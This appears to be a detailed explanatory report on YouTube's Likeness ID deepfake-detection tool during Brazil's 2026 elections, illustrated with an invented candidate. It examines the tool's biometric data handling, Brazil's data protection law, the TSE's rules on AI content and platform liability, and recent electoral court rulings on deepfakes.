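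YouTube can already add AI labels itself, so it might respond faster by labeling a suspected fake while reviewers decide. But one of its criteria for removal is whether viewers have been told that the video is AI-made, and YouTube doesn't say the disclosure must come from the uploader. A label added on Friday night could therefore warn voters but also weaken Vidal's case for removal.

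## What happens to the biometric data the tool collects?

To use Likeness ID, Teresa Vidal, the invented candidate, had to give YouTube an official ID and a video of her face. YouTube got the four items in the table from these and her own uploads. The terms come from YouTube's help page and were the same in April and June 2026.

| Item | Where YouTube keeps it, and for how long | Who can see it | What deletes it |
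| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information from the ID | The candidate's Payments Profile; no time limit given | The candidate; YouTube names nobody else | The candidate, at any time |
| Full legal name | An internal database; up to three years from the last sign-in | Sometimes the channel's other authorised users | Turning the tool off or deleting the account |
| Selfie video | The same database and time limit | Staff reviewing a removal request may see a still | The same |
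| Face template | The same database and time limit | YouTube names nobody | The same |

The three-year limit restarts every time the user signs in to YouTube. If Vidal lost on 4 October and never signed in again, YouTube could keep her face template until October 2029, a year after the next municipal elections. If she kept signing in to the same account, even just to watch videos, the period would never run out.

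A candidate who wants the data deleted after the election should turn the tool off. YouTube says it will then delete the name, selfie video and template, but gives no deadline, and the tool may keep finding matches for up to 24 hours. The candidate has to delete the ID information from the Payments Profile separately. Turning the tool off also ends access to the list of detected videos, so a campaign considering legal action should save the links first.

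If several people have enrolled through one channel, YouTube shows each person's full legal name beside their matches, and everyone with access to the list of matches can read it. That could be unwelcome for a candidate who campaigns under another name, such as a transgender candidate whose ID still carries an old name.

Google told the TSE in its compliance plan that only employees, contractors and agents who need personal information for their work can access it, and that they face discipline or dismissal if they break confidentiality. YouTube may also pass data to outside contractors, or disclose it to comply with a court order or government request. These are general rules for YouTube users' data, and Google doesn't say how they apply to face templates.

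Google told the court that it encrypts the biometric data Likeness ID collects and uses it "exclusively" to build a private reference model. But YouTube's help page says the company also uses the selfie video to verify the person's identity and review removal requests, and may use the biometric templates to improve its software if the person agrees.

### Does Google train AI on the faces?

Training a generative model is easy to confuse with training a likeness detection model. A generative model produces new images or video and could in principle learn to produce a candidate's face, whereas a detection model only recognises faces in existing video.

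YouTube says it doesn't use the enrolment data to train Google's generative models without the person's consent. In March 2026 it had told politicians that it didn't use the data for this purpose, with no qualification about consent. Candidates can tick a separate box to let YouTube use their face and voice templates to develop better detection models, and can untick it later without leaving the tool. YouTube doesn't explain what then happens to a model already trained on the templates.

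CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (December 2025) noted that Google's general privacy policy lets the company use public content, including biometric information, "to help train Google's AI models and build products and features". Despite YouTube's assurances, Dan Neely and Luke Arrigoni, who run the likeness-protection companies Vermillio and Loti, said they would not currently advise clients to enrol. Arrigoni worried that Google could connect a person's name to the actual measurements of their face and make a more convincing synthetic version.

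YouTube replied that Google had never used creators' biometric data to train AI models. It said it was considering clearer wording in the sign-up form but would not change the underlying policy.

Neely and Arrigoni sell services that compete with YouTube's free tool, so their advice calls for some caution. Their reading of the policy is also questionable, since a selfie video sent for verification is hardly "public content", and YouTube has made a more specific promise about it. But that promise is on a help page that YouTube can rewrite, and a candidate may leave a template with YouTube for years.

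Staying out of Likeness ID would do little to keep a politician's face out of the training data for generative AI. CNBC reported that Google had trained Veo 3, its video generator, on a subset of the more than 20 billion videos on YouTube. Vidal's speeches could be in that subset whether or not she enrols. If she does enrol, Google also gets a face it has checked against an official document, which it would not get from the speeches alone.

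### Why does YouTube need an ID?

Privacy critics object that people have to give a platform more identity data to protect their identity. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) reported warnings from privacy advocates that the tool could make it normal to give biometric data to large technology companies. TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its ‘industry-first’ likeness detection tool* asked why YouTube needs an ID from creators whose faces already appear throughout their videos.

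YouTube says the check guards against abuse, which answers TechRadar's question fairly well. A channel full of clips of a senator might belong to the senator, a fan or an opponent, and the clips alone don't show which.

YouTube says it uses the name and selfie video to handle removal requests, but it gives no reason on its help page for keeping the ID information after the identity check is over.

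Most candidates give up little privacy by sharing an image of their face, which is already on their posters. The ID and selfie video are more sensitive because a thief could try to use them to pass identity checks elsewhere, and a face, unlike a password, can't be changed after a leak.

Whether handing over the data is worthwhile also depends on what the candidate gets in return. Malwarebytes quoted one commenter who had supported the tool until the ID upload, and another who would have been more in favour if YouTube acted on reports of fakes. The second comment raises a serious concern in an election, because Vidal has to hand over her ID with no promise that YouTube will act on a fake before the vote. If she refuses to enrol, she can still complain, but her team will have to find the fakes itself.

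### What about people who never enrolled?

To find Vidal's face, YouTube also scans the faces of other people, including children and people who have never heard of Likeness ID. The help page says YouTube discards their data immediately, but it lists no way for them to opt out.

YouTube also denies that it performs facial recognition on these people, saying that the tool identifies only people who have enrolled and "isn't designed to, and can't" identify anyone else.

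Suppose someone uploads a video of Vidal visiting a school, with a cook and eleven children in the shot. If the tool works like ordinary face recognition, it makes a template of each of the thirteen faces and compares it with those of enrolled people. Only Vidal's produces a match. YouTube never learns the cook's name, so its denial is accurate if "facial recognition" means putting a name to a face.

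But the software measured and compared the cook's face in the same way as Vidal's. It failed to identify her only because YouTube had no reference for her. If she enrolled next week, the same software could recognise her in the next upload. "Can't" therefore describes who is currently in the database, which YouTube could change without new technology.

Discarding the data does protect the cook, because without a stored template YouTube can't use this scan to find her in other videos later. But outsiders have to take the deletion on trust, since neither the help page nor the Likeness ID section of Google's plan mentions an independent audit.

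YouTube's promise to discard data on faces that don't match also wouldn't cover the cook if she resembled an enrolled candidate and the software matched her face to theirs. Her video could then appear on that candidate's review list. YouTube's broader statement that it stores no data on people in scanned videos may cover her, but the company doesn't explain how it handles mistaken matches.

### Does the scan fit Brazil's data protection law?

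Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, gives extra protection to "sensitive" personal data, which includes biometric data "when linked to a natural person" (text of the law reproduced by Cremeb, the medical council of the state of Bahia, 2021). Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the legal grounds listed in the law, and the law lists fewer grounds for sensitive data than for ordinary data.

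An enrolled candidate's template is clearly sensitive data, because YouTube creates it to recognise a named person. YouTube relies on the candidate's consent, which the law allows. According to *Hipóteses legais de tratamento de dados pessoais* (2024), a guide from the national data protection agency (ANPD), consent to the use of sensitive data must be free, informed, unambiguous, specific and set apart from other terms.

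YouTube meets much of this standard, since enrolment is optional and has its own step for agreeing to biometric technology. But the same agreement also covers audio for a voice search that YouTube had not yet launched. A candidate who wants only the face search can't agree to that alone at this step, so the consent may not be specific enough.

The cook and the children have consented to nothing. For everyone who hasn't enrolled, YouTube relies on "legitimate interests", a ground that lets an organisation process data without permission when it has a justified purpose and people's rights don't outweigh it. The ANPD's guide states that this ground can't apply to sensitive data. Biblioteca de Segurança's *LGPD aplicação prática das bases legais* (2020) lists the grounds that can:

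- consent;
- a legal or regulatory obligation;
- public policy;
- studies by research bodies;
- the exercise of rights, including in contracts and legal proceedings;
- protection of life or physical safety;
- health care;
- prevention of fraud and security.

The law itself leaves legitimate interests off the list, so Google would gain little by arguing that ANPD guides aren't binding. A legal opinion from the AGU (2025), the federal government's legal service, confirmed that one of the guides isn't.

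So YouTube's position holds only if a stranger's face data is not sensitive. The best argument for that view comes from a submission to the ANPD by Brasscom (2025), a technology industry association. Brasscom proposed that data should count as biometric only if it refers to a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, results from technically extracting or encoding them, and is intended to identify or authenticate that person. An ordinary video of the cook would fail this test. Google could argue that her temporary template fails it too, because YouTube is trying to find Vidal, not to identify the cook.

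The software has to measure the cook's face and compare it with those of enrolled people to find out whether she is one of them, and that looks like identification even when she isn't. Her template is also hard to call anonymous while YouTube holds the video it came from, perhaps with her name in the title. Deleting the template immediately limits the harm, but the LGPD requires a legal ground even for brief processing.

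On balance, this reading fits how the tool works better than Google's does, and it would leave YouTube without a valid legal ground for scanning strangers in Brazil. A court or the ANPD could still disagree. On a help page about AI avatars, YouTube accepts that some face data "may be considered biometric data in certain jurisdictions".

None of the alternative grounds fits easily. YouTube can't get consent from everyone at a rally. The fraud and security ground protects the person whose data is processed when an electronic system identifies or authenticates them for registration. That could support the check on Vidal's ID, but the cook isn't registering for anything. Google might claim a legal obligation under the TSE's election rules, but it would have to explain why those rules require it to scan faces in holiday videos from other countries.

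Any tool that searches for one face in a crowd has to examine the other faces, so a strict ruling could deprive Brazil of this kind of protection altogether unless lawmakers created a legal basis for it. They could attach conditions, such as immediate deletion and outside audits.

### What have the ANPD and the TSE examined?

The ANPD has dealt with face recognition mostly in physical places, including in two notes on gov.br, the federal government's website. A 2025 note on football stadiums includes the view that face recognition there should rely on the LGPD's legal grounds for processing sensitive data. In the other, about schools in the state of Paraná, the ANPD warns that misuse of sensitive data can lead to prejudice and unlawful discrimination. Scanning uploaded videos differs from using cameras at a stadium gate, but both require processing the faces of people who aren't being searched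 for.

The agency's agenda for 2025 and 2026 included more specific rules. As part of that work, the ANPD (2025) asked for public comments on biometric data, and Brasscom's submission was one of the responses. A rule on when a face template becomes sensitive data could settle the dispute over strangers' faces. In a separate note by the ANPD (2025), the agency's enforcement staff also proposed making children's data online a priority for 2026 and 2027, which could lead the agency to examine YouTube's scanning of children.

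Neither the ANPD nor the TSE appears to have published a review of how Likeness ID handles data. In a joint guide for those who process personal data in elections, ANPD e TSE (2022) called data protection essential to defending democracy, but the guide came out three years before YouTube released the tool to creators.

Terra's *TSE e Google lançam ferramenta para candidatos identificarem deepfakes no YouTube* (2026) reported that the August campaign involved candidates registering their facial biometrics. Candidates may reasonably have assumed from the court's endorsement that someone had checked the privacy terms, but there is no public evidence that anyone at the court did.

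## What does Brazilian electoral law say about deepfakes and platforms?

Resolution 23.610, the TSE's 2019 rules on election advertising, had no specific provisions on AI until 2024, when *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* added a duty to label AI content and a ban on deepfakes. *Resolução nº 23.755*, which the judges unanimously approved on 2 March 2026, added a blackout on synthetic content around voting day, wider liability for platforms and a duty to file compliance plans.

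Nunes Marques, who drafted the 2026 changes, told the other judges that they were not meant to threaten and punish people taking part in the election. He wanted more freedom for campaigning in the "real world", which he considered immune to algorithms, and firm limits online. The judges also protected spontaneous political expression in universities and schools, with past complaints of censorship in mind, according to Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*.

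### Labels and the deepfake ban

Campaigns may use AI, but Article 9-B requires whoever is responsible for an advert to disclose it. The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible, and must state that the content is fabricated and which technology was used. Audio adverts must carry the notice at the start. Still images need a watermark and a mention in the audio description, and videos need all three.

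Campaigns don't have to label logos, graphics, improvements to picture or sound quality, or common marketing techniques such as a montage that puts a candidate and an ally in the same photograph. They may use labelled chatbots and avatars, but not to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

The first paragraph of Article 9-C bans the use of deepfake audio or video to help or harm a candidacy, even if it is labeled. The TSE's definition of a deepfake also covers depictions of invented people.

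The definition leaves out still images. A faked photograph of Teresa Vidal, the invented candidate, taking an envelope of cash would come under the article's opening sentence. That sentence bans fabricated or manipulated content in election advertising if it spreads notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts and could damage the fairness or integrity of the election. Vidal would have to prove more than under the deepfake paragraph, which doesn't mention falsehood or damage.

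The TSE's definition of a deepfake doesn't mention realism, and courts have disagreed about whether to require it. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega et al., 2026), a technical note from Artigo 19 and two other Brazilian civil society groups, describes two readings. Under the literal reading, any synthetic version of a person's face or voice counts if it helps or harms a candidacy. Under the other, the material must also be hyper-realistic and look authentic. The TSE left the definition unchanged in March.

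A TSE (2026) ruling on 8 May favours the literal reading. The judges treated the ban as objective and upheld a fine in a case involving Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024. But the court took up the question again on 1 September, in a judgment that could affect more than 50 cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Those cases included simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls. Campaigns therefore entered the last month before the vote without a settled definition.

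Writing before the March changes, the election lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes argued in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* against the split between the two articles. Generative AI can now produce from nothing what once required altering an existing video, they argued, so the rules treat similar material inconsistently. For example, Article 9-B seems to allow a labelled advert in which an AI-generated "ordinary voter" praises a candidate, while Article 9-C bans synthetic video of a fictitious person that helps a candidacy.

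Article 3-C of the 2019 resolution, in the TSE's compiled text (TSE, 2019), applies these rules, where they fit, to political content outside the official campaign period, so posting a deepfake in July would not easily avoid them. Article 33 exempts messages that individuals send consensually in private or in restricted groups. A fake could therefore circulate widely in family chats without breaking the advertising rules, although a public copy on YouTube could still break them.

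### The days around the vote

Article 9-B bans publishing, republishing or paying to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labelled, from 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it. First-round polls close at 5 p.m. on Sunday 4 October, so the ban, read literally, runs from 5 p.m. on Thursday to 5 p.m. on Monday. The fake confession in Vidal's example, posted at noon on Friday, falls within that period.

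Nunes Marques wanted to prevent "unwelcome surprises" at the most critical stage of the election. Boselli and colleagues think the judges had a deepfake from Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before the city's 2025 legislative election, an AI-generated video showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn, and urging people to vote for her opponent Manuel Adorni.

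The same note suggests that the blackout may ban only what Article 9-C already bans all year. The two rules overlap heavily, but the blackout also covers still images and requires no proof that the content helps or harms a candidacy. The blackout would matter much more if the courts settled on the narrower definition of a deepfake, because a cartoonish AI video of a candidate could then be legal until the blackout made it illegal.

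The word "new" is harder to apply. A fake posted on Wednesday doesn't break the blackout by staying online, though it may break other rules. If another channel reposts it on Saturday, a court would have to decide whether it still counts as new.

### What breaking the rules can cost

| Breach | Possible consequence | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI label, a simulated conversation, or AI content during the blackout | Immediate removal of the content or shutdown of the messaging service | A decision by the platform or a court |
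| A deepfake or other fabrication banned by Article 9-C | A fine of up to R$30,000 | A court decision on a complaint |
| Falsely attributing an advert to another candidate, party or person | A separate, additional fine | A breach of Article 57-H of the elections law |
| A breach of Article 9-C treated as abuse of power and misuse of the media | Loss of the candidate's registration or mandate | A finding in an electoral investigation action |
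| Producing, offering or selling a false video about a party or candidate | Criminal penalties | Prosecution under Article 323 of the Electoral Code |

Article 9-H lets a court impose the fine even if the video has been removed. A legal article in Correio Braziliense (2026) attributes the R$30,000 fine to Article 9-B, which would extend it to missing labels. But Article 9-H mentions only Articles 9 and 9-C, so a fine for a missing label alone seems to have a weaker legal basis.

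The heaviest penalty for breaching Article 9-C is loss of the candidate's registration or mandate, but in practice someone must first bring an electoral investigation action, a separate case about abuse in a campaign. The article's wording makes the loss sound automatic because it says a breach "constitutes" abuse and leads to that penalty, while Correio Braziliense describes the loss only as a possible result.

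These penalties deter candidates more than anonymous uploaders. A candidate for governor who commissions a deepfake risks losing the office, while an anonymous uploader has no registration to lose and can't be fined until a court identifies them. Campaigns are also responsible for what they repost, because Article 9 requires them to have checked, with reasonable confidence, that any content they use is reliable, including content from third parties.

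### What must platforms remove without a court order?

Several articles require a platform to act without waiting for a judge. Article 9-B requires platforms to immediately remove AI content that lacks a label or breaks the blackout, whether on their own initiative or by court order. Article 9-D requires them to stop the promotion, monetisation and circulation of notoriously false or seriously decontextualised claims that could affect the integrity of the electoral process, as soon as they detect such a claim or a user reports it. A deepfake of an official announcing a new voting date clearly falls under Article 9-D, but a faked confession by a candidate may not.

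Article 9-E is more useful to Vidal. It makes platforms jointly liable, under civil and administrative law, if they don't immediately take down certain material during the election period. The 2024 list already included anti-democratic acts, falsehoods about the electoral process, threats against electoral officials, hate speech and AI content without a proper label. In 2026 the TSE made three changes:

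- the item on AI now covers synthetic content that breaks any of the resolution's bans, so a label no longer protects a platform that leaves up a deepfake;
- platforms must remove copies, or near-copies, of content that an electoral court has already ordered down, once they know of the decision;
- political violence against women is now on the list.

The article doesn't specify when "immediately" begins. Boselli and colleagues ask whether it begins when someone posts the video, when the platform learns that it is illegal, when the candidate complains or when a court issues an order. They also point out that the item on copies expressly waives the need for a new court order. A platform could argue that the other items therefore require one.

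That argument is weak for unlabelled AI content and for content posted during the blackout, since Article 9-B expressly provides for removal on the platform's initiative. Counting the time for removal from upload would be impractical on a site that receives millions of videos a day. The most workable reading is that a platform becomes liable once it knows about an illegal video and leaves it up, but the TSE didn't write that into the resolution. In his reasons, Nunes Marques repeated the duty of immediate removal without settling the point.

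Article 28 generally makes a platform liable for content it is paid to promote only after it disobeys a specific court order. The 2026 exceptions cover attacks on the voting system, incitement to crimes against the democratic state, calls to overturn the constitutional order and political violence against women. They don't cover an ordinary deepfake. Read literally, the two articles could give a platform more protection when it takes money to promote a deepfake than when it only hosts one. Boselli and colleagues called on the TSE to explain urgently which rule prevails.

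Where an exception applies, the platform must tell the uploader why it removed the content and offer an appeal. The uploader can also ask a court to restore the content, but must show that it was legal. The technical note welcomes these safeguards but criticises the TSE for not extending them to moderation in general.

Article 38-A lets platforms delete accounts only if they are fake or automated, and a court can order a profile's removal only for repeated electoral crimes or repeated falsehoods that the courts have already recognised. The channel that posted Vidal's fake confession has published one video, so it probably wouldn't qualify for removal. But Article 9-E also refers to taking down accounts, and Boselli and colleagues found it unclear how the two articles relate.

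### How does the Supreme Court ruling fit in?

On 26 June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court voted eight to three to declare Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's 2014 internet law, partly unconstitutional, according to Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court modifies the Internet Civil Framework and expands platform liability*. Article 19 had set the general rule that platforms were liable for users' content only if they disobeyed a specific court order. Under the new general rule, a platform can be liable if it ignores a complaint from the person affected.

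The court kept the old rule for offences against a person's honour, such as defamation. A video in which Vidal falsely confesses to taking bribes could well fall under that rule. If so, under the general law, YouTube could remove the video after her complaint but might not be liable unless it disobeyed a court order to remove it.

Elections are a partial exception because, as Boselli and colleagues explain, the 2025 ruling allows electoral legislation and the TSE's rules to apply instead. Article 9-E may therefore give Vidal stronger protection during the election than she would have in an ordinary year, if a court accepts that the article doesn't require a prior court order. Google could respond that the general elections law, like Article 28, still requires such an order before a platform is liable for promoted content.

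The general law continued to change during 2026. Itabira Online, a local news site, reported that the Supreme Court had unanimously settled the final wording of its ruling on 17 June. Two federal decrees took effect on 20 July and replaced a mainly reactive system with duties to prevent harm and manage risks, according to the law firm BMA. Neither decree was specific to elections, but both increased the pressure on platforms to act before a judge ordered them to.

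### Does anything oblige YouTube to match faces?

The resolution does not require platforms to offer face matching. The closest provisions are Article 9-D, which requires platforms to improve their technical capacity to fight electoral falsehoods, and Article 125-B, which requires the compliance plan, but neither specifies a technology.

The TSE (2026) set out the details of the plans in Ordinance 463, which Nunes Marques signed on 27 July. It applies to generative AI tools, public messaging services and services that carry political content from users, if the service or its corporate group has more than five million monthly users in Brazil. Companies had until 16 August, 17 days after publication, to file their plans. Article 4 lets them choose their technical means.

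Companies have less freedom in how they describe those means. The ordinance doesn't allow generic commitments or accept a company's word as sufficient proof of compliance. Each measure needs a deadline, an expected result and a plan for achieving it. Companies may restrict access to sensitive technical details, but the public must be able to see what each measure does, which duty it serves and an overall figure for its results.

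Google's section on Likeness ID gives no enrolment target or count of removal requests, so it seems to lack detail by this standard. Google could defend these omissions because the ordinance lets a company promise to monitor figures that will exist only after the election. Even then, the plan should explain how and how often the company will collect those figures.

The TSE could have asked Google to fill such gaps or ordered a technical audit. It had to give Google at least ten working days to answer each request for information, so there was time for only one or two requests in the 39 days between the launch and the first round of voting.

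A company that files no plan faces public naming, direct supervision by the court and a bar on registering to sell political promotion, which matters only to companies that want to sell it. A company that files on time gets provisional registration before the court has judged the plan. Even if the court later approves the plan, the company can still be held liable for breaking electoral law.

Platforms must report the final result for every target in their plans by 19 December 2026. If Google set no target for Likeness ID, the public may learn little from its report about how candidates used the tool.

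The ordinance addressed two concerns that Boselli and colleagues had raised in March. They feared that plans would stay secret and become a formality, and that companies could avoid filing one by claiming not to sell political promotion. The ordinance deals with much of the first problem by making some of the information public, and it expressly covers platforms that don't offer such promotion.

Platforms must give candidates and parties a dedicated way to report content covered by Article 9-E, and their plans must include estimated response times. Likeness ID couldn't meet that duty alone because it serves people who have enrolled their faces, while the duty also covers parties, coalitions and fakes with no face in them.

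### Going to court

Vidal's strongest option is a complaint (*representação*) to the electoral courts. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.608* (2019) governs these complaints and requests for a right of reply. As a candidate for a state legislature, she would file with her regional electoral court, while a presidential candidate would file with the TSE.

The ordinary timetable is fast for a court, but a complaint filed just before an election may not be decided until after the vote. The elections law gives the other side two days to respond and the court another 24 hours to decide. If Vidal's lawyer filed at 6 p.m. on Friday, the response period would end on Sunday evening, after the polls had closed.

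She would therefore need an urgent order before the uploader replied. Platforms normally have at least 24 hours to comply with a removal order, so Google would have to receive a standard order by 8 a.m. on Saturday for the deadline to pass before voting began. A judge can set a shorter deadline in exceptional circumstances. Article 9-F explicitly allows this for falsehoods about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts, but that doesn't cover a fake about one candidate's honesty.

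The order also has to identify the video. Google asks for the web addresses of specific videos or channels in its training slides for the electoral courts, *Solicitações de Dados e fluxos para remoção de conteúdo*. Even if YouTube refuses a removal request, the lawyer can cite videos from Likeness ID's list of matches.

Courts can also help identify who uploaded a deepfake, which a removal request to YouTube offers no comparable way to do. For data requests, Google accepts an e-mail address, a device number or a web address, but not a name, tax number or telephone number. It also asks for a defined period and the signature of the responsible authority.

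Proof may be easier in court too. Under Article 9-I, a judge can shift the burden of proof to the uploader if proving the manipulation would be excessively onerous for Vidal. The uploader must then show how and at what stages they used AI, and that the information is true.

This power could also be turned against genuine footage. Boselli and colleagues warn that a candidate caught on camera could call the recording synthetic and force an opponent to prove otherwise. The opponent may struggle to do so because ordinary editing leaves no reliable log, someone who reposts a clip may not know how it was made, and AI detectors make too many errors to settle the matter alone. Requiring judges to give reasons offers some protection, but Article 9-J helps more because it lets electoral courts make agreements with universities and other bodies that have experts in digital forensics.

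A court order can affect more copies of a deepfake than a Likeness ID removal request. Once YouTube knows of the order, Article 9-E requires the company to take down identical and substantially equivalent copies without another order. The judge can also notify other platforms so that they act against copies on their services. With Likeness ID, Vidal's team has to report each match separately, and only on YouTube.

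Judges supervising online advertising can order an advert's immediate removal without a complaint from a candidate if the problem is its form or means of distribution. Article 7 doesn't let them do this because of an advert's content, and they must refer such problems to electoral prosecutors. A missing AI label might count as a problem of form, but whether a confession is true is clearly a question of content.

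Candidates and parties have increasingly used the courts against deepfakes. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reported 403 decisions since 2020, with a 356% rise in 2026. One case can also cover many accounts. Four days before the run-off, Nunes Marques suspended posts after President Lula's campaign complained about artificial content on 32 profiles, according to Estado de Minas' *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026).

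### SIADE and the other routes compared

A SIADE alert takes less work than a lawsuit but has much less force, because the July memorandum leaves Google to assess the alert under its own policies. The alert may still get more attention than an ordinary user's report because it carries the court's name.

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeness ID removal request | YouTube, under its privacy rules | None for YouTube's decision | None as an order |
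| SIADE alert | Google, under its own policies | None in the memorandum | None as an order |
| Report under Article 9-E | The platform, which must apply the TSE's rules | "Immediate" removal, with no clear starting point | Possible liability if illegal content stays up |
| Court complaint | An electoral judge | Two days for a response and 24 hours for a decision, or an urgent order | Binding |

The removal request is probably the quickest to file and could also produce the quickest result if YouTube chose to act on Friday night, but only the court can compel removal. If a realistic fake appears two days before the vote, Vidal shouldn't wait for one route to fail before trying another.

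Vidal's press officer could file the removal request and a report under Article 9-E while her lawyer prepared the complaint. The report's wording matters because YouTube may give the uploader up to 48 hours to respond if it treats the video as an ordinary privacy dispute, whereas Article 9-B requires immediate removal of a fake that is unlabelled or posted during the blackout. Citing Article 9-B and keeping the confirmation e-mail would also give Vidal evidence of when Google learned about the video if a court later had to decide whether the company acted in time.

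## When do the court and YouTube judge the same video differently?

When YouTube reviews a removal request, it considers whether the video violates the privacy of the person shown, while the TSE considers whether it breaks election law, which also protects voters and rival candidates. Many malicious fakes violate both standards, including the fake video of Teresa Vidal confessing, which is realistic, unlabelled and likely to turn voters against her. The two are more likely to disagree about jokes, labelled videos and fakes that benefit the person shown.

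| | Likeness ID removal request | Complaint to the electoral courts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can bring it | The person shown, or someone acting for them | Candidates, parties and coalitions, even if the video doesn't show them |
| Realism | YouTube expects it | Necessary for the deepfake ban since 1 September 2026, but not for the labelling rule |
| AI label | Probably makes removal less likely | Compulsory, but doesn't make a deepfake legal |
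| Consent of the person shown | Makes removal unlikely | Makes no difference to the ban |
| Satire | Counts against removal | Protected as political criticism, but AI satire still needs a label |
| Link to the election | Unnecessary | The deepfake ban covers only electoral advertising |

### Five cases from 2026

Five disputes that the TSE ruled on in 2026 show how the two tests differ. For two of them, the facts are in the judgment itself. *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026) concerns Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, and *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) concerns a video of an imaginary football match.

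Two other orders concerned fakes linking Flávio Bolsonaro to Daniel Vorcaro, a banker whose arrest had become a political issue. The few details available come from AI-generated summaries in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Image* and *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro*. The fifth case is the AI video of Jair Bolsonaro from the PL's convention.

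| Content | Platform | Legal ground | What the court did | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrities endorsing Leitão | TikTok | Deepfake ban | Upheld a R$15,000 fine on 8 May | More than 18 months after the 2024 election; the judgment gives no posting or removal date |
| Image of Flávio Bolsonaro and Vorcaro | Unknown | Electoral disinformation | Ordered its removal in June | Unknown |
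| Video of Flávio Bolsonaro and Vorcaro | Unknown | Harmful misinformation in breach of election rules | Ordered its removal in August | Unknown |
| Football match between Lula's team and his opponents | Instagram | No AI label on a realistic attack video | Ordered its removal within 24 hours; the full court upheld the order on 14 August | 62 days from posting to the full court's ruling; the judgment doesn't date the first order |
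| AI Jair Bolsonaro at the convention | Streamed on YouTube | The majority found no electoral advertising | Refused to act on 1 September | 38 days after the convention |

The order that the full court upheld on 14 August was therefore about the football match, not about Vorcaro.

### Satire that looks real

Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy who supports President Lula, posted the football video on 13 June. It showed Lula's side beating a team that included Flávio Bolsonaro, and the caption linked the losers to militias and organised crime. According to the PL's complaint, the video had 30,600 views and Farias had about 727,000 followers. The party wanted the post removed, copies blocked automatically by hash (a digital fingerprint of the file) and other platforms warned.

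André Mendonça granted only part of this. He wrote that satire, exaggeration and sporting metaphors are normal in political debate and don't by themselves justify a court's intervention. But he objected that the players closely resembled real politicians and that he could find no clear notice that AI had made the scene. He did not treat the playful tone as decisive, because people often watch short clips out of context and without paying much attention.

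He ordered the removal of that one post but refused the automatic blocking, which he thought could also catch legitimate criticism and news reports about the dispute. Farias could still post the match again with a clear AI notice.

If Farias had posted the video on YouTube, the PL couldn't have filed a likeness removal request, because enrolment requires a person's face. Flávio Bolsonaro could have filed one, but it would probably have failed because the video is political satire and losing a football match isn't the kind of sensitive behaviour YouTube is concerned about. YouTube might have left the video up with an AI label. Mendonça was also prepared to allow a labelled version, but he wanted the unlabelled one taken down first.

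Mendonça also ordered the removal of a video of Flávio Bolsonaro and Vorcaro from an account called "Brasil Sátira do Poder" (Brazil Satire of Power). His football judgment, which distinguishes criticism from allegations of fact, suggests why a satirical name might not help. Calling a candidate tolerant of criminals can be criticism, but claiming that he met members of a gang or took its money is an allegation that needs some basis in reality. A realistic video of a candidate with a banker can amount to an allegation that the two met.

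YouTube might well have reached the same result if Flávio Bolsonaro had complained. Its reviewers consider whether the content is satire, and a channel's name is weak evidence of satire when the video looks like real footage.

The June image was a still picture, so it would have had to fall under the broader ban on false content rather than the deepfake ban. The OECD's reference to disinformation is consistent with that. Likeness ID would not have alerted Flávio Bolsonaro to the image unless someone put it in a YouTube video.

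### How realistic must a deepfake be?

The TSE applied the deepfake ban most strictly in the Leitão case. Leitão posted a video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. A judge fined him, but the regional court in Ceará cancelled the fine because it didn't believe the video could help or harm his candidacy.

Leitão's lawyers told the TSE that the video was obviously a joke, with editing too crude to fool anyone. They also argued that regional courts had come to require a deepfake to look authentic. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the judge responsible for the case, rejected this. He wrote that the ban is objective, so altering content for electoral purposes violates it, even without proof that the content could mislead voters. All seven judges voted to uphold the fine.

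Under YouTube's rules, this would have been a dispute between Leitão and four celebrities. André Fernandes de Moura, the other party in the court case, couldn't have filed a removal request over the use of their faces. If Swift's representatives had complained, YouTube could have decided either way, because it would have weighed a false political endorsement, which favours removal, against an apparent joke, which doesn't.

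The TSE's strict reading didn't last the year. On 14 August, *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (Fuzeira, 2026) reported that the judges disagreed about how far the ban reached and were unsure what penalties to apply. Mendonça proposed a narrower definition on 25 August, the day before the court and Google launched the Likeness ID campaign. *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições* (Fonseca, 2026) reports that he wanted to reserve the term "deepfake" for audio and video realistic enough to falsely appear authentic. Other AI content would generally need only a label.

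The court adopted a similar test on 1 September. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) explains that content must now be realistic enough to simulate a real recording to count as a deepfake. By five votes to two, the judges also limited the ban to electoral advertising. *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (Coura, 2026), published by the legal news site JOTA, also reports that the majority required realism. Campaigns therefore had a definition for the last month before the vote, but judges still had to decide how much realism was enough.

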